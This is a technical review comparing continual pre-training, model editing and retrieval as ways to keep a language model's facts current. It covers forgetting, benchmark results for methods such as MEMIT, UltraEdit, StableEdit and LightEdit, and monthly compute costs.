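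A model's recall of facts can worsen even when its loss does not, so a developer who monitors only the loss may train for far too long. In an experiment from *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a Llama model with a billion weights trained for 100 passes on documents about chosen subjects. Its average loss fell and then levelled off, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Its accuracy on unrelated tasks dropped sharply within the first ten passes.

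### One round of news

In 2021, Jang and colleagues continued training T5, a model with 737 million weights, for four passes through their collection of news, then tested it on individual facts it should keep, replace or add. The table shows the percentage of test sentences that each version completed correctly. The original model's score on new facts is inferred from the study's FUAR values. The last two methods freeze the part of T5 that processes the input, and train added weights and the part that generates the output.

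| Method | Facts to keep | Facts to replace | Facts to add | FUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5 | 24.2 | 1.6 | About 1.9 | – |
| Training all weights | 12.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 1.08 |
| Training all weights, with replay | 13.9 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 1.74 |
| LoRA | 16.6 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Small second encoder | 20.3 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 0.28 |

Training all the weights made the model forget nearly half of the permanent facts it could recall before. After two passes through the news it still gave French as the native language of the actress Yvonne Monlaur. After the third pass it answered Khmer, and after the fourth "Malaya".

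Replay did worst in this test. Replaying Wikipedia text hardly reduced forgetting, and the model learned fewer changed and new facts. With GPT-2, however, replay prevented forgetting altogether, so the result depends on the model and the testing method.

Repeating a small set of articles made the model forget a lot. When Jang and colleagues trained T5 for eight passes on a tenth of the news, its score on permanent facts fell to 11.9 per cent, although this took only a fifth as many training steps as training on all of it. Splitting the same articles into two successive rounds lowered the score further, to 9.4 per cent. The second round also undid about half of what the first had taught. The model's score on new facts from the first period rose from 8.7 to 20.6 per cent after the first round, then fell to 14.4 per cent after the second.

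With a learning rate 100 times lower than in the main experiment, the model kept 19.2 per cent of the permanent facts instead of 11.2, but it scored 13.6 per cent instead of 18.8 on an easier test of new facts. The high rate therefore explains part of the forgetting in the main experiment.

### Whether replacing facts is harder than adding them

Kim and colleagues criticised editing for dealing mostly with known facts. If continual pre-training added new facts well but replaced changed ones badly, that focus would be an advantage, because editing would be good at the replacements that continual pre-training handles badly. Their benchmark EvolvingQA can test whether continual pre-training has this weakness, since it scores new and changed facts separately.

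T5 was first trained on all of Wikipedia as of February 2023, then updated in six monthly rounds, from March to August, each on the articles that had changed. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over the six months. For changed facts, it shows how often the model gave the current answer and how often the outdated one.

| Method | Unchanged facts | New facts | Changed facts, current answer | Changed facts, outdated answer |
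|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the monthly updates | 5.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Training all weights | 3.4 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| LoRA | 4.4 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to learn changed facts and to drop outdated ones. The updated models scored only about half as well on changed facts as on new ones, but this gap existed before the updates began, when the model had read about neither. Updating with LoRA raised both scores by about a third of a percentage point, while training all the weights slightly lowered both.

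The questions may account for the gap. Some questions about new facts reveal the answer, such as one that asks for the name of the railway station in Niimi (Niimi station). The model also gave the outdated answer only 2.5 per cent of the time, which left little to unlearn, so the test can't show how hard an old answer is to replace. When limited to the outdated and the current answer, the model picked the outdated one in 53 per cent of cases before the updates and 52 per cent after training all the weights.

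Kim and colleagues offer a plausible reason why replacing old facts might be hard. Passages with changed facts produced smaller gradients than passages with new facts, so they moved the weights less. The researchers suspect that an edited passage looks too much like the version the model has already learned. In one example, Wikipedia edited a sentence about where Alaska would rank by size among the world's countries if it were independent, changing only the rank, from 16th to 17th. The models got almost no changed numbers or dates right.

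In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the score on changed facts rose by 8.6 points and the score on new facts by only 1.9. In contrast, Zhao and Zhu controlled what a model had learned before and found that it needed more training steps to replace a fact than to add one. A strongly learned old answer probably slows an update, but EvolvingQA doesn't show that continual pre-training is worse at replacing facts than at adding them. Its clearest result is that the model learned very few facts of either kind in six rounds of training.

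### Six models and newer web pages

Öncel and colleagues are much more optimistic. They continued training six open models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on educational web pages crawled after each model's knowledge cutoff. They then tested the models on Daily Oracle, a benchmark of true/false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news. Questions about events before the cutoff test what a model has kept, and questions about later events test what it has learned.

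Their main score is Macro-F1. For each possible answer, such as "yes", let P be the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right and R the share of questions with the answer "yes" that it gets right. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the possible answers. The measure penalises a model that favours one answer. If half of the answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" has an accuracy of 0.5 but a Macro-F1 of only 0.33.

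| Model | Original training tokens per weight | Change in Macro-F1 after the cutoff | Change before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Average | – | +0.043 | +0.027 |

Both averages are statistically significant. The smallest changes mean little by themselves, because repeating a training run could shift a score by 0.015. Öncel and colleagues also report each model's results at the best of several learning rates, which slightly favours the updated versions.

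General abilities hardly changed. Average accuracy on 13 standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the original for every model. The largest losses were in everyday reasoning, where OLMo2-7B's accuracy fell from 64 to 58 per cent on the CommonsenseQA test. On difficult school science questions, OLMo2-1B's accuracy rose from 41 to 45 per cent.

Training on more text added little knowledge. Of the three models trained on both the 6-billion-token and the 40-billion-token selection of pages, only OLMo2-1B scored higher with the larger one, by 0.02. Gemma-3-1B scored practically the same after seven passes through the smaller selection as after one.

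Developers usually fine-tune a model to follow instructions before releasing it, which could erase what an update taught. Öncel and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of OLMo2-7B, one with the update and one without. On true/false questions about events after the cutoff, the updated version got 57 per cent right and the other 52 per cent. A further stage of training on preferred answers raised the updated version to 59 per cent. The same stage slightly lowered the updated Llama-3.1-8B's scores, but it still did better than the version without the update on multiple-choice questions.

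Öncel and colleagues attribute the smaller gains of heavily trained models to saturation. A network stores many facts in overlapping patterns of weights, so a small model that has already learned from a huge amount of text may have little room to store new facts without disturbing old ones. With only six models, the link between heavier training and smaller gains could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16). The two OLMo models also differ from each other in size as well as in tokens per weight, as do the two Llama-3.2 models. Llama-3.1-8B, the exception to the pattern, had less room to improve because it already had the highest true/false score on events after its cutoff.

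### Answers gained and answers lost

An average score can rise even when a model has forgotten a good deal, so Öncel and colleagues also counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The table gives both as percentages of all questions for three of the six models.

| Model and question type | Gained, before cutoff | Lost, before cutoff | Gained, after cutoff | Lost, after cutoff |
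|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, true/false | 26.0 | 9.3 | 25.3 | 13.1 |
| OLMo2-7B, multiple choice | 7.8 | 5.7 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, true/false | 13.3 | 10.4 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, multiple choice | 8.2 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, true/false | 7.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, multiple choice | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

OLMo2-7B improved the most, but it lost about one correct answer for every two it gained on true/false questions about recent events. The averages support the phrase "without catastrophic forgetting" in the paper's title, but a user who relied on one of the lost answers would still be worse off.

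The exact rates are uncertain. The gains and losses for OLMo2-7B imply that its true/false accuracy after the cutoff rose by 12.2 points, but the paper's accuracy figures show a rise of 9 points, from 54 to 63 per cent. True/false questions also exaggerate learning and forgetting, because a model that guesses will change many answers between two tests without learning or losing anything. Guessing affects the multiple-choice figures less, but they still show losses of up to 10.8 per cent.

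Gains and losses went together. Across 191 combinations of model, settings and test, the share of answers lost was roughly

lost = 0.60 × gained + 0.025

A run that corrected 20 per cent of the answers would typically spoil 14.5 per cent. Runs that corrected less than about 6 per cent typically lost more than they gained. Higher learning rates increased both gains and losses, and at the highest rates the losses equalled or exceeded the gains in four of the five models tested.

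A model that stops giving a learned answer may still retain some trace of the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned invented facts one after another. Some models stopped giving an earlier answer but still assigned it a raised probability. This may help a researcher recover the fact, but a user still gets the wrong answer.

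### What the rising scores measure

Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions about pages published after the most recent training text, so no model could have read the answers. Scores still rose for five of the six models. The average gain across all six was 0.028, about two-thirds of the average gain on the main set of recent questions.

An experiment with successive updates supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on web pages from three six-month periods, one period at a time, and tested it on every period after each round. The table shows the Macro-F1 scores.

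| Period of the questions | Original model | After text from early 2024 | After text from late 2024 | After text from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 |
| January–June 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| July–December 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| January–June 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 |

The score on events of early 2025 rose by 0.059 after continual pre-training on pages from early 2024 alone. The next two rounds, which included pages from early 2025, added 0.023. Most of the improvement therefore can't have come from text about those events.

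Some of the gains may still come from useful knowledge. A model that knows who held office in 2024 can make better guesses about 2025, which is how Öncel and colleagues explain the gains. Part of the gains probably comes from the models learning to answer "yes" and "no" more evenly, which improves the score without adding a fact. On recent true/false questions, Gemma-3-1B's Macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60, but its accuracy rose only from 56 to 60 per cent. The two measures can differ this much only if the original model gave one of the two answers too often.

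In the same experiment, the score on events before the cutoff was almost unchanged after three rounds, and the final model did about as well as one trained on all the text at once. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a second round made forgetting worse.

### The part played by old pages

The two studies probably got different results mainly because they used different text and learning rates. Jang and colleagues used only news articles, repeated them several times and trained at a high learning rate. Öncel and colleagues used web crawls, which repeat many older pages, and they give this built-in replay as the main reason scores rose for events before the cutoff.

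The researchers did not test the explanation by training without the old pages. They believe nobody could do so cleanly, because most developers keep their original training text private and removing repeated pages across crawls lowers the quality of what remains. The result therefore applies to developers who update with broad web crawls. It provides little evidence about training a model only on this month's news or a company's own new documents.

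*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) trained a language model on documents with new facts about people or products, without including any old text. The model's recall of old facts dropped while it could still recall almost none of the new ones. According to the paper, training first moves the model towards whatever the new answers have in common, and this shift also affects its answers to questions about old facts.

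The later effect on old facts depended on what the new facts were about. When they were arbitrary facts about invented people, the model had to learn each answer separately, so the shift soon stopped being useful. Recall of old facts then recovered before slowly declining again. Facts about real people and products are more relevant, since real updates concern real subjects. With these, the common features kept helping the model choose answers, so the shift remained. Recall of old facts never recovered and kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

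Methods meant to protect old knowledge can fail too. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses changes in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 and separately tests facts that stayed the same. SDFT, one such method, trains a model on the new facts while drawing on the model's own earlier predictions. Over three updates, the model's F1 score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

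### Training a model in time order

If training on old pages helps a model retain old facts, it may also make new ones harder to learn. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 6 billion weights from scratch at the research laboratory Kyutai. Each was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens of web text. One model, part of a project called Kairos, processed the crawls in chronological order, and the other processed them shuffled, as is usual in pre-training.

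They tested both on KairosQA, a set of 7,167 questions about facts that changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. A typical question is who was head coach of the Charlotte Hornets, a basketball team, in a given year. The answer is James Borrego for 2019 and Charles Lee for 2024. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options include correct answers for neighbouring years, so a model has to know who coached the team in the year in question.

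The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020 and then declined, falling almost to chance for 2024, although its training text ran through that year. Versions trained on less text showed the same pattern, so more training didn't fix this. Fabre and colleagues think repetition is the cause. A fact from 2019 can appear in every crawl from 2020 to 2024, whereas a fact from late 2024 appears in only the last few. The other open models they tested, including versions of Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen, also did worse on recent years.

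The chronological model showed the opposite pattern. The researchers saved a finished version at the end of each year of training text, and each version did best on the year just before its text ended. The final version's accuracy is given below. Guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Year in the question | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1 |
| 2019 | 33.2 |
| 2020 | 32.4 |
| 2021 | 33.8 |
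| 2022 | 35.2 |
| 2023 | 38.2 |
| 2024 | 38.6 |
| 2025 | 38.3 |

The two models ended up about equal on general language tests. The chronological one had lagged for much of training, probably in part because the older crawls were of lower quality.

Training on recent text last therefore made the model more current but also made it lose some older knowledge. The advantage is real but modest, since even for 2024 the model chose the wrong option more often than the right one. The comparison is also uneven, because the chronological model's text ran from 2018 to 2025, while the shuffled model, which Kyutai had trained before the project began, used text from 2020 to 2024. The chronological model therefore had an extra year of pages that looked back on 2024. Fabre and colleagues argue that the extra text from 2018 and 2019 gave it no advantage, but this doesn't rule out an advantage from the 2025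 text.

The researchers kept the learning rate high from one year to the next and lowered it only on copies saved for testing, so Kairos also doesn't test updating a finished model. A developer who wants this benefit has to plan for it from the start, or at least keep a copy of the model from before the learning rate fell.

Attempts to recover the older facts failed. In the last 30,000 training steps, Fabre and colleagues mixed equal parts of text from 2025 and 2020. This slightly improved multiple-choice answers about earlier years but worsened those about 2021 to 2025. Changing the proportions only changed which period's answers got worse. In TiC-LM, a mix containing half old text had removed forgetting on average, but that study replayed text from every earlier month throughout training and measured loss rather than multiple-choice accuracy. Averaging the weights of the yearly versions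 did even worse, scoring 24.6 per cent on questions about 2024, which is no better than guessing.

### Frequent facts and rare ones

How well a model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the fact's subject appears in the text. Fabre and colleagues divided the KairosQA questions by the subject's Wikipedia page views, a rough guide to how often it appears in the training text. When the final chronological model had to write its own answers about 2024, its F1 score (here, word overlap with the correct answer) was about 0.40 for the most popular tenth of subjects. The score was 0.17 for the fourth tenth and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the less popular half.

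Even the less popular half is fairly well known, because the researchers limited KairosQA to roughly the most popular fifth of the subjects that met their other conditions. A village mayor or a small company would be far below this range.

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* also identifies frequency as the strongest predictor of whether a model learns or keeps an updated fact. Models briefly improved on frequent subjects and then got worse. They hardly improved on rare subjects, several of which no model learned. The same was true of OLMo, which trained on text of the same kind as its original training data, so unfamiliar text can't be the reason.

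Critics say that model editing neglects new facts. Continual pre-training can add facts about subjects that did not exist before, but it works worst when there is little text about a subject and the model has no earlier knowledge of it, as with a new company like Norvane. It is most likely to succeed in adding facts that many pages repeat, such as the result of a national election.

A developer can make a model more likely to learn particular facts by choosing different sources or by having another model rewrite important documents, as EntiGraph does. Training repeatedly on the same few documents is a poor substitute, since the repetition caused much of the forgetting in Jang and colleagues' experiment. Replaying old text also protects knowledge unevenly. For questions whose answers change over time, Zhao and Zhu's updated model forgot past answers that the replayed text left out, but its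 accuracy on unrelated facts did not drop.

None of these measures lets a developer specify which facts the model learns and which it keeps. The developer chooses the training text, but has to test the model afterwards to find out whether it has learned a particular minister's name or forgotten a particular birthplace.

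## Editing, continual training and retrieval compared by accuracy and cost

Editing and retrieval both let a developer choose exactly which facts to update. The largest comparison of the two on real changes uses WikiBigEdit, a benchmark that Thede and colleagues built from half a million Wikidata updates. The comparison also includes further training, but on question-answer pairs instead of running text.

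### Half a million changes from Wikidata

A program builds the benchmark from pairs of Wikidata snapshots, with little human work:

1. It compares two snapshots and separates the triples that changed or appeared from those that stayed the same.
2. It drops triples that would make poor questions, such as those with very long names. It also drops any subject and relation with several objects, so a case like Ronaldo's two teams never enters the test.
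3. GPT-3.5 turns each remaining triple into a question and an answer.
4. GPT-4o-mini rewrites each question twice, once in plain words and once in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective.
5. For the locality test, the program pairs each update with a similar fact that has a different answer and should not change.
6. For two-step questions, it looks for updates that form a chain. The podcast takes its name from the iPod, and Apple makes the iPod, so the question asks who makes the product that gave the podcast its name. About 4 per cent of the updates can form such chains.

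Thede and colleagues ran this program on eight intervals between 1 February and 1 July 2024. The smallest interval produced 26,790 question-answer pairs and the largest, April, 121,754. Together, the eight intervals contain only 6.9 million tokens.

Many of the updates are old facts that were recorded late. One question, for example, asks for the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who lived in the eleventh century. The five models in the study, all with 7 or 8 billion weights, scored between 41 and 50 per cent before any update. The same paper lists 82 per cent of the questions as unsolved, which is hard to reconcile with those scores. Partial credit for matching tokens, which is common in editing tests, could explain the difference.

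### How the editing methods fared

On Llama-2-7B, ROME, MEMIT and R-ROME (a repaired version of ROME) fell to nearly zero accuracy on the updates within about 250 edits. WISE kept up with retrieval for the first 500 edits, then declined, and by 10,000 it was no better than the unedited model. It did the same on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. So none of the four methods still had a useful gain at the end of the first of the eight intervals.

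As in earlier studies, MEMIT did less damage when it applied all the edits in a single batch. When Thede and colleagues used it to make 10,000 edits at once, the model remained usable, though its accuracy on the updates was lower than before editing. With batches of 1,000 or 5,000, the first batch worked, but later ones made the model unusable.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning on the same facts

The trained rival was a LoRA adapter, which went through each interval's questions and answers ten times. Thede and colleagues tried it in two forms. In the plain form, training simply continued from one interval to the next. In the merged form, they averaged the weights after each interval:

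merged weights = 0.75 × weights before the interval + 0.25 × weights after it

Each round therefore moves the model only a quarter of the way towards the newly trained weights, which limits the damage to earlier knowledge.

The retrieval system stored every question with its answer. For each test question, it found the two most similar stored questions and put them, with their answers, in front of the test question. The table shows the published accuracy figures, in per cent, averaged over the five models.

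| Test | Before updates | Plain LoRA | Merged LoRA | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated questions | 45.4 | 52.8 | 63.3 | 97.1 |
| Plain rewording | 43.3 | 47.2 | 58.3 | 84.3 |
| Rewording in a character's voice | 37.7 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 72.6 |
| Two-step questions | 40.1 | 36.7 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| Locality | 45.0 | 37.7 | 55.7 | 54.1 |

Retrieval's 97 per cent score means little because the test repeats questions that are already in the store with their answers. On the reworded questions, which are a fairer test, retrieval leads merged LoRA by 19 to 26 points. The two methods score about the same on the last two tests.

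Some of the gains did not come from learning new facts. Scores on the locality questions rose by about ten points with both merged LoRA and retrieval, although neither was meant to teach the answers to those questions and retrieval left the weights unchanged. The stored or trained examples probably show the model how to phrase a short answer. If this effect raised the other scores by about as much, it accounts for over half of merged LoRA's 18-point gain on the updated questions.

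Plain LoRA did well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, but then lost ground, and merged LoRA overtook it. Plain LoRA's average includes a failure on Mistral-7B, which scored 29 per cent, far below its starting point, while the other four models averaged 59 per cent. Retrieval also lost ground, though less than plain LoRA. As the store filled up, it more often fetched the wrong entries for reworded questions from earlier intervals.

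The comparison between LoRA and the editors is uneven. LoRA was trained on all of an interval's facts together, ten times, whereas the editors in the main test applied their edits in sequence, without repeating any. The experiments on cycling through edits showed that this difference alone can determine the result.

### Newer editors on the same benchmark

Thede and colleagues concluded that editing methods were unsuitable for updates on this scale. This was fair for the four they tested, but later editors do much better. Gu and colleagues used several of them to apply the first 17,000 or so updates to Llama-3-8B. The unedited model answered 25 per cent of the edited questions correctly, compared with 34 per cent after editing with WISE, 63 with AlphaEdit, 75 with RLEdit and 80 with UltraEdit. On two-step questions, AlphaEdit destroyed an ability the original model had, cutting its score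 from 26 per cent to almost zero, while UltraEdit raised it to 36.

StableEdit is a successor to UltraEdit. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) first observed that the second half of a long sequence of edits worked better when applied after the first half than when applied on its own. They attribute this to UltraEdit's running averages, which get more accurate with every edit and so keep the weight changes small and nearly independent of each other.

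StableEdit builds on this in two ways. It makes some practice edits first, so that the averages are reliable from the start. It also replaces UltraEdit's number-by-number rescaling of the gradient v with full whitening:

ṽ = Σ^(−1/2) (v − μ)

Here μ is the running mean and Σ is the running covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Using Σ removes the correlations that UltraEdit leaves in. After 500,000 updates, accuracy with StableEdit was 72.4 per cent on the edited questions and 66.9 per cent on the reworded ones, compared with 69.0 and 63.6 per cent with UltraEdit.

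Merged LoRA scored 64.8 and 59.8 per cent on Llama-3-8B, so the best editors now appear to be ahead of it. Their test was also harder, since Gu and colleagues scored all the edits at the end of the sequence, while the LoRA figures describe each interval just after the model had trained on it. But the studies used different versions of Llama-3-8B, which scored 25 and 47 per cent before editing, so a lead of a few points could easily come from differences in set-up. Retrieval's lead on reworded questions is too large for such differences to explain. Ma and colleagues checked general language abilities only up to 30,000 edits.

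### The comparison nobody seems to have made

None of these results test continual pre-training, because LoRA was trained on the same short questions and answers as the editing methods, in a form close to the test and without any surrounding articles.

No published study appears to test an editing method and continual pre-training on the same updates. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes benchmarks by Jang, Kim and their co-workers that compare continual pre-training methods with one another. Editing studies compare editing methods with one another, and sometimes with fine-tuning or retrieval.

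A fair test would give the same set of factual changes to the editing method as triples and to the training run as articles, then ask both models the same questions. It would also have to test for information in the articles that the triples leave out, because learning that information is the main reason to train on articles. Without such a test, a claim that either method is more accurate rests on studies with different models, facts and scoring rules.

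### What a month of updates costs

Costs are easier to compare, at least roughly. WikiBigEdit found 121,754 usable changes in April 2024 and 101,550 in May, so this example assumes a developer wants to make 100,000 changes a month to a model with 8 billion weights.

**Editing.** The total time is the time per edit multiplied by the month's 100,000 changes. Ma and colleagues measured 0.10 seconds per edit for StableEdit, or 2.8 hours in total. Older editors take far longer. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, measured 11.8 seconds per edit for MEMIT, or nearly two weeks in total, and few models would still work after that many edits.

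**Continual pre-training.** In the smaller of their two set-ups, Öncel and colleagues trained on 6 billion tokens, using one machine with eight H200 graphics processors. Their paper gives no running time in its account of the training, but TiC-LM offers a yardstick, with 40 processor-hours for 2.9 billion tokens and 3 billion weights. Training time grows roughly in proportion to both numbers, so this round would take

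40 × (6 / 2.9) × (8 / 3) ≈ 220 processor-hours

or a little over a day on eight processors. The 6 billion tokens came from about 16 months of web crawls, however. With the same strict filter, one month's share would need only about 14 processor-hours.

**Retrieval.** Here the main cost comes with the questions. Reading a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight in the model, and training on it takes roughly six. If the model has P weights, the training round has T tokens and retrieval adds r tokens to each question, then training costs 6PT and retrieval costs 2Pr per question. The two are equal after

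N = 6PT / 2Pr = 3T / r

questions. With 6 billion training tokens and 1,000 extra tokens per question, N is 18 million. The size of the model cancels out.

| Method | Assumption | Processor-hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| StableEdit | 0.10 seconds per edit | 3 |
| RLEdit | 0.22 seconds per edit | 6 |
| AlphaEdit | 6.0 to 13.9 seconds per edit | 167 to 385 |
| MEMIT | 11.8 seconds per edit | 326 |
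| Continual pre-training | 0.4 to 6 billion tokens | 14 to 220 |
| Retrieval | 1 million questions, 1,000 extra tokens each | 12 |
| Retrieval | 100 million questions, 1,000 extra tokens each | 1,220 |

The studies used different processors, so only the large differences in this table are meaningful. Retrieval takes little compute for a company tool with a few thousand users, but it takes more than any other option for a popular chatbot if every question needs a lookup. The new editors take little compute however many questions users ask.

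The amount of retrieved text matters as much as the number of questions. WikiBigEdit's entries average about 14 tokens, so retrieving two adds fewer than 30. This raises the break-even point with a 6-billion-token round to over 600 million questions. Measured times are less favourable to retrieval than this arithmetic. Thede and colleagues found that retrieval roughly doubled the time for a pass through the model. Jung and her co-workers' system, described below, added only about 10 per cent, but its store held 1,000 facts, compared with half a million in Thede's.

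Processor time also doesn't measure all the work involved. A person or program has to notice each change and write it down before it can be edited into a model or added to a store of short facts, whereas continual pre-training and web search both work from ordinary text. But a newly trained base model has to go through instruction tuning again before release. The methods also differ in the hardware they need. Gu and colleagues could edit a model with 7 billion weights on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, a much smaller setup than an eight-processor machine.

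### The case for leaving the weights alone

Some researchers think developers should give up editing altogether. He, Song and Sun (*Knowledge Updating?*, 2025) compared ten editing methods on three models, with 10 to 100 edits, and let the models write their answers freely. They tested each method on the edited question, rewordings of it, unrelated questions and questions that build on the new fact. No method did well on all four, and most got sharply worse as the number of edits grew, even within this small range.

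They argue, in part, that changing the weights to add a few facts puts at risk the far larger body of knowledge the model learned in pre-training. It's also hard to list every consequence of a new fact in advance. A developer can record that Donald Trump is president again, but is unlikely to record which school the president's grandchild attends. A model that has the new fact in its input can work out such consequences when a question requires them.

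Selective contextual reasoning, proposed as an alternative to model editing, needs no training. A search tool picks the stored texts closest to the question, and the model judges whether they are relevant. Relevant texts go into the input, and if there are none, the model answers from its weights as usual. This adds a step for each question, but answers to unrelated questions stay the same unless the model misjudges relevance.

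LightEdit, the system by Jung and colleagues, gives the job of judging relevance to a small classifier, which they trained on just 1,000 examples. It also deals with a model that clings to its old answer. For each candidate x for the first token of the answer, the idea is to compute

score(x) = log p(x | stored facts, question) − α log p(x | subject, relation)

The first term measures how likely the model is to give an answer when the new fact is in its context. The second measures how likely that answer is without the fact, and α is 0.2. Suppose the old answer has a probability of 0.5 with the new fact in context and 0.8 without it, while the new answer has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01. Without the correction, the old answer would rank higher. With it, the old answer scores −0.65 and the new answer scores about 0, so the new answer ranks higher.

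The next table shows their results, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B after 1,000 sequential edits. Locality here counts every unchanged answer, whether right or wrong.

| Test | AlphaEdit | LightEdit |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE: edited questions | 91.4 | 95.4 |
| zsRE: rewordings | 57.3 | 94.8 |
| zsRE: locality | 37.9 | 99.7 |
| CounterFact: edited questions | 71.4 | 99.7 |
| CounterFact: rewordings | 64.1 | 81.4 |
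| CounterFact: locality | 53.3 | 97.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 36.6 | 68.0 |

The unedited model scored 68.1 on MMLU, so LightEdit did no measurable harm. The classifier accounts for most of LightEdit's locality. When Jung and colleagues removed it and gave the model everything the search tool returned, locality on zsRE fell to 46 per cent. Although retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, irrelevant facts in the input therefore changed more than half of the unrelated answers, which is as bad as the result for many editors.

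A thousand facts is a small store, though. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the selection step may slow down as edits accumulate and that α may need retuning for other models and subjects.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

Retrieval is weak on two-step questions. In WikiBigEdit, the question about the podcast doesn't contain the word "iPod", so a search for similar questions has little chance of finding the entry that names Apple. The software found both necessary facts for only 10 per cent of the two-step questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them. Thede and colleagues searched only once per question. A system that searches again after finding the first fact should do better, but it would need more input and take longer to answer.

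Retrieval can also fail when the right page is among the search results but the model still gives the old answer. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested this with 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company figures and drug labels. They first ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, with its own web search. They then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same ten search results for each fact, always including the page with the right answer.

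Search greatly improved every model's accuracy. Luna answered 23 per cent of open questions correctly without search and 93.5 per cent with its own search. The open models scored between 86 and 95 per cent with the fixed search results, excluding questions they declined to answer. These accuracies are far higher than any that editing or continual pre-training has achieved on facts this recent.

The remaining errors often occurred when a model searched but opened none of the results. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once, got 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna opened no page in 54 per cent of its searches. With the fixed results, answers were out of date 6.4 per cent of the time when a model opened no page and 1.3 per cent of the time when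 it cited a page it had opened.

Those two rates combine results from strong and weak models, and the weakest model opened the fewest pages, so the difference might be due more to the models than to reading. A more direct test used 50 outdated claims about sport. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of them when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was already in its input. Qwen3-8b, a smaller model, still accepted 8 out of 49 with the page in its input.

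Walters and colleagues tracked the two competing answers in such cases through the layers of three open models. When Qwen3-8b got a footballer's new club wrong, the new club was often ahead of the old one in the upper layers and fell behind just before the output. The prompt also contained a false statement naming the old club, so the new page was competing with that statement as well as with the model's memory. The experiment therefore can't show how often memory alone would override the page.

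Outdated knowledge in a model may still make retrieval less effective, so it makes sense to consider using the methods together. In the EntiGraph experiment, the model that had trained on the documents and could also retrieve them did slightly better than one that could only retrieve them.

### Facts that change quickly and facts that change slowly

Where a fact should be kept depends largely on how often it changes. Retrieval allows updates at any time, as Thede and colleagues note, citing *FreshLLMs* (2023), a study of models connected to a search engine. A model's weights are only as current as their last update, which is recent enough for some facts.

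Suppose a fact changes every τ days, the developer updates the model every M days, and L days pass between the end of the training text and the release. A change falls on average in the middle of an update period, so the model gives the old answer for M/2 + L days. As long as M + L is no more than τ, the share of time it is wrong is

(M/2 + L) / τ

If a country changes president every four years, a model updated every five months, about the pace of Anthropic's recent cutoffs, and released two months after each cutoff is out of date about who is president 9 per cent of the time. Monthly updates would cut that to 5 per cent. For a football team that changes coach every two years, the figures are 18 per cent with five-monthly updates and 10 per cent with monthly ones. No realistic update schedule can keep up with a monthly unemployment figure or a share price, so the model needs to look those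 up.

This assumes that the update teaches the fact, but continual pre-training reliably teaches only facts that many pages repeat. Retrieval therefore suits obscure facts, even those that rarely change. For example, one WikiBigEdit question asks for the rail spacing at a small Turkish station. Training a model on that fact would be wasteful because almost nobody will ask for it.

Training is better suited to slow-changing knowledge that many answers depend on. A new programming language or a reformed tax system affects questions that don't mention it by name, and a system can only look up what it recognises as relevant. The two-step results weakly support this, because merged LoRA nearly matched retrieval there after trailing it badly on single facts.

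### Jobs that still suit editing

The usual example of when editing is useful is an urgent correction, such as when a model names the wrong person as the culprit in a criminal case. The next training round may be weeks away and might not fix the error. An edit to a model with 8 billion weights takes seconds, even with the slower methods.

If the developer runs the model on its own servers, though, a stored correction is even faster. LightEdit needs no measurable time to add a fact, and deleting one is as simple. Editing has the advantage when the developer has no server of its own between the user and the weights, because an edited correction is part of the model file. Examples are a model that runs offline on a phone or in a car, and an open model that other people download and run with their own software.

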